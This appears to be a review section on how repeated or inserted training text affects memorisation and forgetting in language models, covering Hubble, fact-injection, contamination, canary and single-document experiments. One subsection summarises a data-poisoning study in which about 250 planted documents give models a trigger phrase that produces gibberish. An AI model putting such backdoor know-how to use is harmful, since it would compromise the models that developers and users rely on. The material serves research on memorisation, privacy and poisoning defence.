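Deduplication changes the number of copies of millions of texts at once, so it can't show how much each additional copy matters. Carlini and colleagues estimated this by observation, using the copies already in the training data of GPT-Neo, a family of open models. The share of sequences that the models could complete rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. When the same approach was applied to T5, another model family, sequences with 138 to 158 copies were unexpectedly more likely to be memorised than those with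 159 to 196. Many of the sequences in the 138 to 158 group were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict.

Random assignment removes such differences between the texts at each dose. Wei and colleagues used it in Hubble, whose eight main models have either 1 billion or 8 billion weights and were trained on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination, the team trained a standard model on the plain corpus and a perturbed model on the same corpus with inserted texts. These included passages from books and Wikipedia, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions, each randomly assigned a dose from 0 to 256 copies. All the copies together came to 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 percent of the larger. These shares are far below the shares of repeated data that Hernandez and colleagues tested, and the perturbed models did no worse than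 the standard models on general tests.

The table shows how easily the inserted texts could be detected in the largest model, which had 8 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the chance that a random inserted text has a lower loss than a random text of the same kind that the model was not trained on. A value of 0.5 means that insertion made no detectable difference.

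| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One copy left almost no trace by this measure, while 64 copies left an unmistakable one. The number of copies needed for a text to count as memorised also depends on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the model's loss on it, but it took 16 copies for the model to reproduce such passages noticeably more often. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model could almost always fill in a missing detail when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name.

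On some tests, inserting a single copy of a question and its answer raised the models' accuracy on that question, but rarely on other questions from the same test. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the models did not transfer answers from one format to another. Inserting more copies of the multiple-choice questions made the models less accurate on fill-in-the-blank versions of them.

The main result is that memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies in the larger of the two corpora, even though both perturbed models of a given size trained on the same inserted texts at the same doses. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data. The experiment clearly supports dilution, but two corpus sizes are not enough to show that only the ratio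 matters, which would mean that 20 copies in 500 billion tokens have the same effect as four in 100 billion.

Dilution probably works because the model has more time to forget between copies. A text with 16 copies appears about once every 3,000 steps in the shorter runs and once every 15,000 in the longer ones. To study the effect of timing, the team trained six more models with 1 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. The model trained on the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while the one trained on them only in the last quarter had memorised more than the model that received them throughout. The copies were equally close together in both quarters, so the difference must come from their timing.

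Memorisation decreased with corpus size but increased with model size. At the same dose, the 8-billion-weight models memorised more than the 1-billion-weight models, and their memorisation became measurable with fewer copies.

To check for interactions, Wei and colleagues trained three extra models, each with only one group of inserted texts. Each model gave nearly the same results for its group as the model trained with all three, which makes large effects between the groups unlikely. This comparison doesn't test for effects within a group, such as one biography making another harder to remember.

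### A near-constant number of planted documents

Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Hubble's. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to give a model an unwanted behaviour. In their main experiment, the attack aimed to make the model produce meaningless text whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more ordinary text.

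Models of every size needed more than 100 planted documents, and about 250 were enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. If the models had needed a fixed share of planted tokens, the largest would have required more than 20 times as many documents as the smallest.

Part of the explanation is that model size and corpus size grew together in these runs. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. Hubble supports this, since its larger models also memorised texts from fewer copies. But model size can't explain the whole result, because Souly and colleagues also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the behaviour still appeared after roughly the same number of planted documents.

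The two experiments also tested different kinds of learning. Hubble measured how well a model remembers the particular words of each text. The planted documents had different wording but all taught the same simple association, and the model only had to learn that association. Ordinary text probably contained little that would contradict it, so the model may have forgotten it more slowly between examples than it would forget a passage from a book. (It did forget to some extent. In a separate experiment with a different planted behaviour, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.)

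The number of copies also matters, because dilution is easiest to see when a text is only partly memorised. At 64 copies, Hubble's largest model had memorised the inserted texts well enough for near-perfect detection, even in the larger corpus. The 250 planted documents are well above that number, so a fivefold or larger increase in ordinary text might make little visible difference. The number of planted documents needed to produce the behaviour was also only roughly constant. In the 600-million-weight models, it ranged from about 150 to 250, which is wide enough to hide a modest effect of dilution.

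A larger corpus can therefore make a model less likely to recite a passage that appears 16 times, without doing much to stop it from learning something that a few hundred documents all repeat. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the research that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

### When the copies are not identical

Wei and colleagues also trained models on paraphrases of the biographies and some of the test questions instead of exact copies. At high doses, the 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases recalled details of a biography from the name alone better than the model trained on exact copies. (Experiments with invented facts have also found that models forget facts faster when the copies are exact.) But the models trained on paraphrased test questions still could not answer those questions in their original wording.

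A model can train differently on each copy of the same text. Some developers use fill-in-the-middle training, which prepares a model to fill a gap in a document, such as a missing section of computer code. The training program cuts a document at two random points and moves the middle part to the end, so that the model predicts it from the text before and after it. The cuts fall in different places in each copy, so the model predicts a different section each time.

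To compare fill-in-the-middle training with ordinary left-to-right training, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two models with 3 billion weights on about 103 billion tokens each. Most of the data was web text, and about 5 percent was excerpts from old books. They divided 33,720 excerpts into twelve equal groups and included each excerpt between 1 and 128 times, depending on its group. They had first scored every excerpt with a model trained only on the web text, so that they could make the groups equally predictable at the start.

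They then gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and counted the next 32 as extractable if the model gave the whole continuation a probability of at least 0.1 percent. Across all numbers of copies, 3,279 continuations were extractable from the left-to-right model and 2,230 from the fill-in-the-middle model, about 1.0 and 0.7 percent of those tested. But at 128 copies, the fill-in-the-middle model had the higher extraction rate. Its rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of copies, while the left-to-right model's rate rose less with each additional copy. With longer continuations, the fill-in-the-middle model needed more copies to overtake the left-to-right model.

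Von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that repeating the same exercise makes a model very confident about a few long passages, while varying it spreads the learning over many shorter pieces. The test may also have favoured the left-to-right model, because the fill-in-the-middle model had never trained on the book excerpts in their normal order. When they tested the fill-in-the-middle model in its own format, it still relied mainly on the text before the gap. Replacing that text with an unrelated passage reduced recall much more than replacing the text after the gap.

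The comparison uses one run of each kind. A second pair of models, with 1 billion weights, showed the same pattern on a measure that gives credit for partial matches, but they reproduced too little text verbatim for the main test to be repeated.

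## Inserting fictional facts at known training steps

Most experiments with repeated text measure the model only at the end of training. To follow how a model learns a fact from one exposure to the next, researchers insert the fact at known steps and test the model after each update. They usually invent the fact, so that the model hasn't seen it before the first insertion and they control every exposure after that.

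*FictionalQA* (2025) is a dataset of realistic writing about invented events, designed so that a model can't infer its facts from the rest of the corpus. The model may still guess them, so researchers measure how much the probability of the right answer changes instead of assuming that it starts near zero.

### Ten injections over 1,000 steps

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2. They started the 1-billion and 7-billion-weight versions from checkpoints taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They restored the optimizer state and continued with text the models had not yet trained on, in batches of 2,048 rows of 2,048 tokens, or about 4 million tokens per step.

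GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars led by a statesman named Zorgon. The team put each passage at the start of a row of training data and cut the same number of tokens from the row's end. They injected 40 of the passages ten times each with identical wording, once every 100 steps. They injected another 40 on the same schedule but paraphrased them differently each time, and they injected the last 40 only once. After 1,000 steps they stopped injecting passages and trained on ordinary text for 1,500 more.

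Each passage had 15 probes, for a total of 1,800. A probe is a sentence that ends in a target phrase, and its score is the log-probability the model gives that phrase. Five probes tested memorisation by repeating a sentence from the passage, such as one ending in "under Zorgon's leadership". Five paraphrased those sentences but kept the same targets. The other five tested composition, which required the model to combine information from several sentences. One of these described Mars's diplomacy with the moons of Jupiter and ended with the name of the resulting agreement.

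### Measuring gains and forgetting

Let ℓ(q, t) be the log-probability of probe q's target at step t. It does not peak immediately after an injection, because the optimizer's running average of past gradients spreads the effect of each batch over many steps. In these runs, a batch's contribution to that average shrank by a tenth at every step, leaving about half a percent after 50. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the peak within 50 steps of each injection. They call the step where it occurs the local acquisition maximum. If the i-th injection happens at step tᵢ, then:

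t_LAM(q, i) = the step t with the highest ℓ(q, t), where tᵢ < t ≤ tᵢ + 50

Effectivity is the gain from one exposure:

effectivity(q, i) = ℓ(q, t_LAM(q, i)) − ℓ(q, tᵢ)

Retainability is their name for retention, the share of the total gain that survives t steps after the last peak. If there are N injections and t_pre is the last step before the first of them:

retention(q, t) = [ℓ(q, t_LAM(q, N) + t) − ℓ(q, t_pre)] ÷ [ℓ(q, t_LAM(q, N)) − ℓ(q, t_pre)]

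Suppose a model trains on a fact twice, with these invented values:

| Moment | Log-probability of the target (nats) |
|---|---|
| Before the first injection | −8.0 |
| Peak after the first injection | −7.4 |
| Just before the second injection | −7.7 |
| Peak after the second injection | −7.2 |
| 500 steps after that peak | −7.6 |

The effectivity is 0.6 nats for the first exposure and 0.5 for the second. The total gain at the last peak is 0.8 nats, and 0.4 nats remain 500 steps later, so retention is 0.5. The target's probability peaks at 2.2 times its original value and then falls to 1.5 times. Even at its peak, the probability is below 1 in 1,000, so the model would almost never state the fact, although it has measurably learned something about it.

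These formulas compare the model with its own earlier checkpoint, not with a twin trained without the injections. If ten injections also make the model better at predicting GPT-4's writing style, the measured gain includes that improvement.

### What each exposure added

The log-probability rose sharply after each injection and then partly fell back before the next one, so it increased over the ten injections. The rises were largest on the memorisation probes, smaller on the paraphrased probes and smallest on the composition probes. When each injection used a new wording of the passage, the gap between the memorisation and paraphrased probes almost disappeared.

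Identical copies produced larger rises than paraphrases on all three kinds of probe. But those gains faded faster, and the two conditions were at a similar level 1,000 steps after the injections ended. In *FictionalQA*, training on bare lists of invented facts improved a model's answers least, and training on more varied documents improved them more.

The larger model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but the amount of earlier training made no clear difference. The 7B checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than the one trained on 170 billion. The later checkpoint's learning rate was almost two-thirds lower, which could have hidden an improvement, so the team repeated the test with the same constant learning rate for every checkpoint, using a sixteenth of the normal batch size to save computing. They again found no improvement. They suggest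 that models trained on more text know more facts because they have had more exposures to them, not because they learn faster. The result may not hold for the very start of training, which they did not test, and the earliest 1B checkpoint behaved erratically.

### How quickly the gains faded

Retention fell in roughly a straight line when Chang and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps since the last peak:

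retention at t₁ − retention at t₂ ≈ a × log₁₀(t₂ ÷ t₁)

The decay constant a measures the speed of forgetting. If it is 0.25, the model loses 25 percentage points of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another 25 between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but it is a logarithmic decline. (In a power law, the logarithm of retention would fall in a straight line.)

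The table shows the decay constants for the checkpoints at about 500 billion tokens. Each cell lists the figures for memorisation, paraphrased and composition probes, in that order.

| Model and rows per batch | Identical copies | Paraphrased copies |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2,048 rows | 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.21, 0.23, 0.15 |
| 7B, 128 rows | 0.31, 0.29, 0.26 | 0.31, 0.32, 0.26 |
| 1B, 2,048 rows | 0.24, 0.22, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.26, 0.19 |

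In the 7B model at normal batch size, forgetting was faster after identical copies than after paraphrases on every kind of probe. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason deduplication improves models. However, the difference vanished or reversed in the other two rows. The two conditions also used different passages, which may explain some of the difference. The evidence that paraphrasing slows forgetting is therefore weaker than the main comparison suggests.

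Chang and colleagues also conclude that large batches help models retain facts. With a smaller batch of 128 rows, each exposure produced a larger gain, probably because the passage made up more of the batch, but the model then lost that gain faster. However, the team tested only two batch sizes, and they reset the optimizer state in the small-batch run but restored it in the normal one. A model that gains more from each exposure can also retain more of the fact overall, even if it loses a larger share of the gain.

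Forgetting was slower at the latest 7B checkpoint, where the decay constant for memorised identical copies was 0.20. A lower learning rate seems to explain this, since the difference disappeared when all the checkpoints had the same rate. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, also affects forgetting.

### Whether a fact can be too rare to learn

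If the straight line continues, retention eventually reaches zero. Chang and colleagues argue that if a fact's exposures are further apart than the time this takes, the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long it trains. They call this limit the learnability threshold. It would help explain why the models in Kandpal and colleagues' study rarely gave correct answers to questions about facts with few relevant documents.

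The team measured the rises and about 1,500 steps of forgetting after the last injection, and extrapolated the rest. For memorised identical copies in the 7B model at 500 billion tokens, the line reaches zero after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. That is nearly 17 times as long as they measured, and at 1,500 steps the line is still at about 30 percent. They spaced repeated injections 100 steps apart, so they did not test whether gains accumulate over longer intervals. They also did not test whether the models could state the facts. They present the threshold as a hypothesis and note that the real one may differ from the point where the line reaches zero, for example because the corpus contains related facts.

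Banaei and colleagues tracked the effects of single exposures for much longer. Their treated run retained 68 percent of the peak effect after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39 percent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 percent after 12,000 to 16,000. Their first measurement came an average of 495 updates after each exposure, by which time some of the gain had already faded. Chang and colleagues' line, measured from the same late starting point, would give about 72, 41 and 15 percent. The close agreement must be partly luck, because the two experiments used different models, batch sizes and tests. Still, it suggests that forgetting keeps slowing in roughly this way well beyond 1,500 steps.

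Neither experiment shows retention reaching zero. Bordt and Pawelczyk came closer when they replaced whole batches of training text with batches the twin never trained on. The treated model's loss on a substitute batch was lowest about 25 steps after the exposure, then climbed back to the twin's level. Their curves plot the average loss on a batch, which could hide a small remaining gain.

Even if a single gain does fade to nothing, the threshold need not be sharp. Suppose that every exposure brings the same gain, that gains add up, and that each fades along Chang and colleagues' line. After many exposures, the total levels off because the oldest gains have gone. Just before the next exposure, the total is about 27 times a single gain if exposures come every 100 steps, 2.4 times if every 1,000, and 0.12 times if every 10,000. The model would retain almost nothing of a fact that appears every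 10,000 steps, even though that interval is well inside the supposed limit. On these assumptions, a fact's probability can rise further the more often the fact appears, with no sudden change at 25,000 steps.

In Banaei and colleagues' run, the effect of repetition also grew gradually, almost in proportion to the number of copies. One copy of a scientific paper raised its log-likelihood by 0.023 nats per token, two copies by 0.040, four by 0.080 and 32 by 0.726. The effects of two copies added up even though the copies were typically thousands of updates apart. But the whole run lasted 23,852 updates, which was too short to test intervals longer than the projected limit.

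*Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) shows that the general argument is at least consistent. It simulates 10,000 separate memories. Each exposure moves a memory towards its target, and all memories shrink by 1.5 percent every 32 updates. Memories with frequent exposures approach their targets, while those with rare exposures stay far below. However, the simulation assumes that forgetting happens at a constant rate and that memories aren't connected, so it can't show that language models work this way.

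Evidence from real facts is mixed. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers continued training existing models on documents with updated knowledge. Gains were small and brief for subjects that had been rare in the original training data, and the models never learned about several of them. But *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models newly learned 8 percent of the facts that appeared in only 1 to 10 pieces of text during a 20,000-step interval, and forgot 5.2 percent of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. Neither study assigned frequencies at random, and some of the rare facts may have been easy to guess. Together, the results suggest that models learn rare facts less often but can still learn some of them.

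### Adjusting a fact's frequency during training

Bordt and Pawelczyk set a target for the model's knowledge and had a program adjust the dose of inserted text to reach it, whereas the usual design fixes the dose and measures what the model learned. They took four of Chang and colleagues' invented passages, had a language model paraphrase each one 10,000 times, and wrote four specific questions about each passage.

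Every 1,000 steps of their 100,000-step run, the program measured the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers. It compared this with a target that rose steadily from 0 to 0.08:

target at step s = 0.08 × s ÷ 100,000

If the model was more than 5 percent below the target, the program doubled the number of paraphrases for the next 1,000 steps. If it was more than 5 percent above, the program halved the number. These adjustments caused large swings in the number of insertions, so the researchers limited each change to 256 texts after step 19,000 and to 64 after step 59,000.

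The measured probability followed the target with a lot of noise and ended at 0.05, short of 0.08. The finished model answered 25 percent of the questions about the invented facts correctly. The program had inserted 26 million tokens, or 0.012 percent of the training data, about 0.003 percent for each passage.

Bordt and Pawelczyk treat that last figure as a rough estimate of how much text the model needs to learn one passage reliably. "Reliably" overstates the result, since only a quarter of the answers were correct. A schedule that inserted most of the text near the end of training might also need much less. The program had to keep the model near a rising target throughout training, so it inserted many paraphrases early, and the model probably forgot much of what it learned from them. Bordt and Pawelczyk also note that paraphrases written by a small language model may carry less information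 than natural text.

### Forgetting benchmark questions

Contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, can make a model look more capable than it is. In the same run, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted questions from seven benchmarks together with their correct answers. They spread the copies evenly over training and held out 10,000 other questions. Four copies of a question raised accuracy by about one percentage point relative to the held-out questions, and 144 copies raised it by 19 points.

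To measure forgetting, they inserted another group of questions only between roughly 30 billion and 60 billion tokens, then trained on ordinary text for another 150 billion. Most of the advantage disappeared. The effect remained statistically significant for questions with 144 copies, but not for those with 12 or 36.

Oddly, a significant effect also remained for questions with only four copies. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that those questions were easier than the held-out ones. Testing the uncontaminated twin on both sets would check this, since it would show the same advantage if the questions were easier. If Bordt and Pawelczyk are right, the result at 144 copies needs the same check.

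The experiment set out to replicate *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, and its findings agree with that paper's. The replication is not fully independent, because Bordt co-authored both papers. According to the earlier paper, contamination can have no effect at all when the training data is large enough relative to the model and the number of copies. Developers can't rely on this for questions that appear late in training. In Banaei and colleagues' run, documents inserted in the last few thousand updates retained 82 percent of their peak effect, compared with 21 percent for those inserted in the first 4,000.

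The late documents also had much smaller peaks, because the learning rate was falling towards zero. The two differences nearly cancelled out, so early and late documents had similar effects on the finished model. If Banaei and colleagues had tested only that model, they might have concluded that it had forgotten nothing.

### Which canaries leave the clearest trace

Privacy researchers insert canaries into training data to find out how easily someone could tell that a text was in it. Bordt and Pawelczyk compared canaries made by adding a short string to the end of an invented conversation. The string consisted of random tokens, tokens that are rare in ordinary text, or tokens to which the model assigned very low probability at that point. The strings were 1, 8 or 32 tokens long, and each conversation appeared 1, 4 or 16 times.

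Conversations with rare tokens were the easiest to detect, followed by those with unlikely tokens and then random ones. Repeating a conversation with a rare-token canary 16 times instead of once doubled the measured privacy risk. The other kinds left a clear trace only at 16 copies. Earlier fine-tuning results showed the same order, which seems to hold in pretraining as well.

Bordt and Pawelczyk used the same rare token for all 4,000 conversations in a condition, so the model trained on that token thousands of times even when each conversation appeared only once. The experiment therefore does not show that a model can remember a rare token from a single exposure.

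They also tested a canary that changes no words. A model represents each input token as a list of numbers, and they added a little random noise to these numbers in some of the training text. Later, they calculated the direction in which changing the original numbers would most affect the model's loss. If that direction matched the noise more closely than expected by chance, they took it as evidence that the model had trained on the marked text.

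With a single exposure, this method detected training text better than the rare-token canary did, while the model's loss on ordinary conversations was not useful for detection. But the noise test requires the saved noise and access to the model's weights, whereas the other tests need only the model's predictions. Part of its advantage may come from this extra information rather than from a stronger memory of the marked text.

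### Inserting an invented category

Categories let a model apply what it learns to new cases. Someone who knows that aeroplanes are fast will expect a red aeroplane to be fast too, but not one with a broken engine. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) studied this with two invented categories, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. They trained 68-million-parameter models from scratch on simple children's stories and inserted a story about one of the categories every 100 samples.

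Some of the inserted stories repeated a general rule, such as "valins are poor", without qualification. Others described individual members of the group that fitted the rule, members that did not, or circumstances that made the rule more or less applicable. One model trained on all the types of story in random order, and another trained on them in order of difficulty.

Mun and colleagues tested each model by comparing the probability it gave the word "fast" after different sentence beginnings. The probability should be highest for pezzdens with new engines, lower for pezzdens in general, about the same for blue ones, lower still for those with a heavy load, and lowest for slow ones. The pass rate is the share of neighbouring pairs in this sequence that the model ranked correctly.

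Models trained on the plain rule kept it for irrelevant details such as colour in 90 percent of comparisons, but a helpful circumstance raised their expectation in only 3 percent. Models trained on stories about circumstances passed 35 percent of comparisons with irrelevant details and 62 percent of those with helpful circumstances. Models trained on stories about exceptions largely lost the rule, passing 17 percent of comparisons with irrelevant details. The random mixture had the highest overall pass rate, at 51 percent, compared with 47 percent for the plain rule and 41 percent for exceptions.

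Mun and colleagues conclude that a mixture of stories produces more flexible knowledge than repetition. The overall rates are weak evidence for this, since ranking at random would score about 50 percent. The number of repeats may also have contributed to the difference, because the models trained on a single type of story went through their data four times, while those trained on mixtures went through a larger dataset once. The large differences on individual comparisons are better evidence that the content of the inserted stories matters. Chang and colleagues varied only the wording of their passages, so their experiment could not have found this.

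Some of the results may depend on sentence form. Almost all the models gave "fast" a higher probability after "the slow pezzdens are" and "the blue pezzdens are" than after a longer phrase about pezzdens with a heavy load. That order is wrong for "slow" and right for "blue", but in both cases the short phrase with one adjective came out higher. The team had also removed the word "fast" from the ordinary stories, so the models had little chance to learn that slow means the opposite. This removal can't be the whole explanation, because larger models trained on ordinary text ranked weakened cases above contradictory ones only 10 to 24 percent of the time.

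## Changing a single passage or document

Inserting or removing many texts at once doesn't show how much any one of them contributed. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the contribution of a single document to a model's performance on that same document. They call it counterfactual memorisation:

mem(x) = average M(x) over models trained with x − average M(x) over models trained without x

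M(x) measures performance on document x, here the share of its tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. If models trained with a letter correctly predict 70 percent of its tokens and models trained without it predict 45 percent, the letter's score is 0.25. The averages run over random choices of the other training documents and over the randomness of training itself.

For each of three corpora, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models with about 112 million weights each. Every model received a random quarter of the corpus's 2.1 million documents, so any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300. They used the same 400 models to score every document, because training a separate set for each one would have taken too much computation.

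Tables, text in capital letters and text in several languages scored highest, followed by news reports of particular events. Pages made from a template scored low because the models trained without them were still trained on close copies. The hardest texts also scored low, since even the models trained on them could not predict them well. The models were trained for 60 passes over their data, so the scores are probably much higher than a single pass would produce.

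### Many models or one matched pair

A more direct design trains two models that differ in only one document. Zhang and colleagues decided against it because they expected random variation between the two runs to hide the effect. To find out how many models they needed, they split their 400 models into separate groups and compared the document rankings from each group. Small groups produced different rankings, but groups of 96 or more produced nearly the same one. *TRAP* (2026) likewise explains that an estimate from a single pair of models trained on random halves of the data is correct on average but noisy.

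Averaging over many models estimates what a model design tends to memorise across possible runs. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, distinguish this from what one particular model has memorised. A developer who wants to know whether a released model has memorised someone's letter needs an estimate for that particular model.

Even with many models to compare, the effect of one document is usually hard to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights on random halves of web datasets. They then tried to predict whether a model had trained on a document from its loss on that document. When models made one pass through a typical amount of data, the test ranked a training document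 above an unused one less than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Doubling the number of comparison models from 128 to 256 improved this by only 0.2 percent.

A model can recite a text that has a low score. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, each on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Some of the answers had four near-copies in the set, each with one token changed. Including a pair in training lowered the loss on it by an average of 1.41 if it was unique, but by only 0.50 if it had near-copies. Yet when asked the questions, the models reproduced the answers with near-copies far more closely than the unique ones. Removing one copy makes little difference if the others remain, just as a model can still state a fact after some of the documents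 that mention it are removed.

### One passage at step 200

Speck and Shepard used matched pairs, but repeated the experiment with eight seeds. For each seed, they trained an untreated twin and three treated runs, 32 runs in all. The first treated run received a 194-token passage about Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer. The second received a passage in the same style about an invented session pianist, Gizmo Harrington, and the third received random characters. Each text was inserted into one row of one batch at step 200 of 9,536, when the learning rate reached its peak.

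The four runs with a given seed had bit-for-bit identical weights at step 199, which the researchers confirmed by comparing hashes of the weights. They also chose the two prose passages so that each changed the batch's gradient by almost the same amount, about 2.2 percent.

To measure learning, they compared the two runs that had received prose, since those runs differed only in the passage:

effect on passage A = loss on A in the run trained on B − loss on A in the run trained on A

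The table gives this effect in nats per token, averaged over the seeds.

| Passage | 50 steps after insertion | End of training | Minimum detectable effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pianist | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Real drummer | 0.044 | −0.009 | 0.079 |

After 50 steps, the effect was positive for both passages and all eight seeds, so the models clearly learned something from a single exposure. At the end of training, neither effect differed detectably from zero.

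The minimum detectable effect helps to interpret that null result. It is the true effect size that the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting at the 5 percent significance level, and it depends on the number of seeds and how much the results vary between them. If the pianist passage had kept its whole gain of 0.039 nats, the test would very probably have detected it, so the model forgot at least some of what it had learned. The drummer result doesn't support the same conclusion, because that passage's initial gain was well below the 0.079 nats that the final test could reliably detect.

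Speck and Shepard's figures imply 95 percent confidence intervals of about −0.01 to 0.03 nats for the pianist passage and −0.07 to 0.05 for the drummer passage. The pianist passage could therefore have retained more than half of its gain, and the drummer passage all of it. The experiment supports the conclusion that the effects decayed, but not that either disappeared completely.

Comparing the treated runs with their twins would have been misleading. At the end of training, the largest difference between them was 0.052 nats, on a passage that those treated runs had never trained on. The changed row had altered the rest of training in ways unrelated to its content. Ten steps after the insertion, the treated runs and their twins differed by less than 0.0001 nats in training loss. The gap grew to about 0.01 nats by step 300, then slowly shrank to about 0.0015. The curve was nearly the same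 whether the inserted text was prose or random characters.

Neural networks often amplify small disturbances in this way. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small image classifiers that were identical except for a tiny change to the weights. Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to lead the two networks to clearly different solutions. The same kind of change had much less effect when made half a percent of the way through. Speck and Shepard's insertion came about 2 percent of the way through, which would be after the most sensitive period if language models behave similarly. Even if two models are exact twins before the change, the change can still set off this kind of divergence.

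### Three ways to compare the finished models

Weight distance is the straight-line distance between two models, with each model's weights treated as the coordinates of a point. A treated run ended an average of 235 units from its twin, and twins with different seeds ended 533 units apart, so altering one row moved the model 44.1 percent as far as changing the seed did. Almost all of this movement happened in the first half of training, while the effect on the passage itself was fading.

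The interpolation barrier measures how much worse a blend of two models is than the models themselves. *Learned, Then Lost* takes the measure from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), which used it to compare networks trained on the same data in different orders. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two models and α is the share of the first in the blend:

barrier = maximum over α of {L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂)]}

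L is the loss on text that neither model trained on. If both models have a loss of 3.2 nats and the worst blend has a loss of 3.35, the barrier is 0.15. Speck and Shepard measured the loss at 21 points between each pair of models. The barrier between a treated run and its twin averaged 0.148, which is 3.0 percent of the 4.93 average between twins with different seeds.

They conclude that the inserted row moved the model within the same basin, a connected region of low loss. The low barrier supports this, but the contrast between 44.1 and 3.0 percent is harder to interpret. Two models can make identical predictions with their internal units in a different order. Their weights would be far apart, and a blend of them could perform badly because it would average unrelated units. Models with different seeds usually order their units differently, which inflates both the distance and the barrier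 between them. Treated runs and their twins started from the same weights, so this affects them much less. A low percentage on either measure therefore does not directly measure how similarly two models behave.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the problem of ordering by comparing activations, the numbers inside each model as it processes text. Let X and Y hold the activations of a layer in the two models, with one row per input and each column shifted to average zero:

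CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is close to 1 if inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other, and reordering the units doesn't change its value. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced the measure for neural networks and found that it could match corresponding layers in networks with different initial weights.

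Across GPT-2's layers, CKA between treated runs and their twins was 0.937 to 0.997, compared with 0.88 to 0.99 between different seeds. Because even different seeds score this high, CKA has little room to show the effect of one passage. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes a case where CKA stayed high after a change to the activations cut accuracy by more than 15 percent. In another case, moving a single data point reduced CKA almost to zero without making the classes harder to tell apart.

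Before training the models, Speck and Shepard registered one main test, of whether the two prose passages produced different barriers. The barriers differed by 0.007. The minimum detectable effect was 0.032, about a fifth of the average barrier between a treated run and its twin, so a difference much larger than 0.032 is unlikely, but smaller ones remain possible. The result also applies only to these two passages. The experiment could not have separated truth from familiarity, because the passage about the real drummer was true and he appeared four times elsewhere in the training data, while the invented pianist appeared nowhere else.

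### Thousands of documents in one run

By contrast, Banaei and colleagues repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B only once, but inserted one document from each of 7,814 randomised pairs. They used the Allen Institute's own run of that stage as the comparison. The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once in the training data. These pairs consist of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

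On average, inserted documents gained 0.0221 nats per token more than their held-out partners (95 percent confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229). This means the model gave each token of an inserted document a probability about 2 percent higher, on average, than it would have without the insertion. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs. For papers inserted more than once, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies and showed no sign of levelling off by 32 copies.

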